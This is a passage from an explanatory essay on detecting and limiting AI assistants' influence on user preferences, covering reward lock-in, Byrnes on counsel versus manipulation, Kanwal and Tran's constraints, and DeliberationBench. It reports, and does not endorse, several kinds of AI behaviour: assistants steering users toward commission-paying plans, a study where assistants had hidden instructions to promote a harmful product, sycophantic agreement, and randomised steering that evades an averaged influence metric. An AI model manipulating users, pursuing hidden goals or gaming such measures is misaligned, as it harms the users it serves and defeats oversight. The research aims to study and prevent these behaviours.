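Treating the January answers as final would stop the assistant from gaining by changing her, but it would also leave no room for her to learn. Carroll and colleagues call this danger "reward lock-in". If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, a system that serves those initial preferences will show him conspiracy theories forever. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a man named Charlie while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It would encourage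 those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

They compare eight objectives that such a system could pursue, and find that each either leads to undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. One of the overly cautious objectives resembles P*, but it considers the different people the user might become instead of different framings. It accepts a course of action only if all of these possible selves would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that doing nothing always passes this test, so the system would probably often recommend it.

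A baseline is more useful for flagging possible steering than for proving it. If an assistant's users change their answers much more often than similar people without the assistant, and mostly toward the plan that pays a commission, someone should investigate. The baseline has to be collected by someone else or before the first conversation, because an assistant that conducts the opening interview has already begun to influence the answers.

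### Counsel and manipulation

An investigator would then need to tell good influence from bad. Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), argues that nobody has found a definition that separates the two for an AI that understands people well. Byrnes works on the safety of possible future AI with motivations like those of the human brain, and he makes no claim about language models.

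He thinks people rely on an intuition about free will to decide what counts as manipulation. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act back to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated him. This treats a person's will as if nothing caused it. But what Ahmed wants depends on his biology, his surroundings and the last person he talked to. The better an AI can predict how Ahmed's desires respond to what it says, the harder it becomes to separate its influence from his own will.

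The words "counsel" and "manipulation" don't help much either, since people tend to choose between them based on whether they approve of the influence. Byrnes fears that an AI with its own goal and a sincere wish not to manipulate people would slowly win them over to that goal and think it was giving good advice.

He reviews several possible definitions, and readers defended some of them in the comments:

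- **Compare her with what she would want if the AI did nothing.** Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, proposed this as a stopgap, admitting that it penalizes counsel along with manipulation. Byrnes objected that even plain facts change what people want. Harms replied that his penalty applies to basic values and not to plans. The AI may tell her that a shop is closed, but shouldn't tell her harrowing stories about pigs to change how much she cares about them. Byrnes then conceded that his objection might be overstated, though he still doesn't know how to give a brain-like AI such an abstract goal.
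- **Make the AI indifferent to what she ends up wanting.** This is close to Christiano's rule. Byrnes likes much about it but thinks an AI can't explain something difficult without caring whether she understands, and her understanding affects what she wants. One reader suggested that the AI could aim for her to understand the evidence and remain indifferent to the conclusion she draws.
- **Let her judge.** Another reader would instruct the AI to report anything she might consider manipulation. A third replied that an AI with its own aims would look for methods she wouldn't object to at the time, although she would object to them now.

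Another suggestion from the comments, which could be tested on a real assistant, is that the result of counseling people should depend on who they are, while an observer can predict where manipulation will lead them without knowing anything about them. For insurance, the test would be whether healthy people and people with chronic illnesses still choose different plans after talking to the assistant. But good advice also leads different people to the same answer when one plan is worse for everybody, and an assistant could pass the test by steering each group to a different bad plan.

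Byrnes calls his conclusion a guess. One reader objected that some cases are clear-cut, which can be true even without a sharp boundary. The assistants in Sabour and colleagues' experiment, which had secret instructions to promote a harmful product, are surely among them. A rule against lying and hidden goals would cover those cases without a general definition.

The stability test only partly avoids Byrnes's problem. Once the list of framings exists, nobody has to decide whether a particular wording is manipulative, because a stable choice is the same under every wording on the list. But whoever writes the list has to decide whether an hour's talk about plan A counts as another framing, as new information, or as something that has changed the user. That decision requires much the same distinction that Byrnes couldn't find.

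### Judging the path of change

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that an AI system can't avoid influencing what people want, so designers should set limits on how it does so. They describe preferences as having layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values, and propose five constraints on how these may change over time:

1. The layers should not conflict too much with one another.
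2. Looking back at the end, the person should endorse what happened.
3. The system should not move her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have been.
4. It should not make her factual errors worse.
5. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The first two constraints would allow an assistant to make a user's choices stable by changing her preferences. For example, she might want the cheapest plan today but also value security for her family. The assistant could remove the conflict by talking her out of worrying about security, and she would then approve of the result because she would judge it by her new preferences.

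The third constraint does more to prevent this. Let θ stand for her preferences, π for the assistant's way of behaving and π₀ for a baseline, such as leaving her alone. The influence at time t is the distance between her expected preferences in the two cases:

Δ(t) = d(E[θ under π], E[θ under π₀])

Kanwal and Tran limit both Δ(t) at each moment and its sum over time. In the insurance example, θ could be the share of framings under which she chooses A, which would stay at 0.75 if the assistant left her alone. With a limit of 0.2 at any moment, the assistant could get her to choose A under four of the five remaining framings but not the last, so it couldn't make A look stable. Keeping her there for ten weeks would also add 2 to the sum.

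However, the formula compares averages, so it can miss some steering. An assistant could flip a coin to decide whether to persuade her to choose A under every framing or under only half of them. Her expected share would still be 0.75, so Δ(t) would be zero, even though her preferences would be certain to change. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes would detect this steering.

Choosing the baseline is the harder problem. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline for an educational system might be what a human tutor would do, and they acknowledge that leaving someone alone is a poor baseline if she is already heading toward addiction. They leave open which baseline to use, how large the limits should be and how to measure preferences that nobody can observe directly. They offer the framework as a sketch and have not tested it on a system or a person.

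### Judging the process

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares an AI's influence on opinions with that of deliberative polls, which many people consider fair, so the researchers don't have to say which views people should end up with. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answer questions about policy, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and answer again. If conversations with an AI shift opinions in the same direction as these polls do, the researchers count that as initial evidence that its influence is acceptable.

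Researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls and had 4,088 people each talk to one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed a set of the proposals, and the rest talked about travel. Among those who discussed policy, about 44 percent said the conversation had changed their views. Their average shifts on the proposals tended to match the shifts in the polls, while the travel group showed no such pattern. The six models had similar effects, although participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

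The match was incomplete, because the polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together and the AI conversations did not. The polls had also narrowed the spread of people's answers, but the spread grew slightly after the conversations, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this explanation. If they are right, the stability test would have a problem too, because an assistant that agrees with its user could make her first answer more stable without giving her any reason to hold it.

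Experts decide what goes into the briefing materials, so the benchmark again relies on someone's selection, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn developers not to train models to match the polls. An AI might sometimes inform people better than a poll did, and a matching shift in opinion doesn't show that people changed their minds for similar reasons.

No deliberative poll exists for most personal decisions, but someone could run a version for insurance. A random sample of customers would read balanced materials, question independent advisers and then choose a plan. Researchers would compare their choices with those of customers who had talked to the assistant. If only the assistant's customers moved toward plan B, the developer would need to explain why. The researchers would be comparing averages, so they couldn't tell whether the assistant had steered any particular customer.
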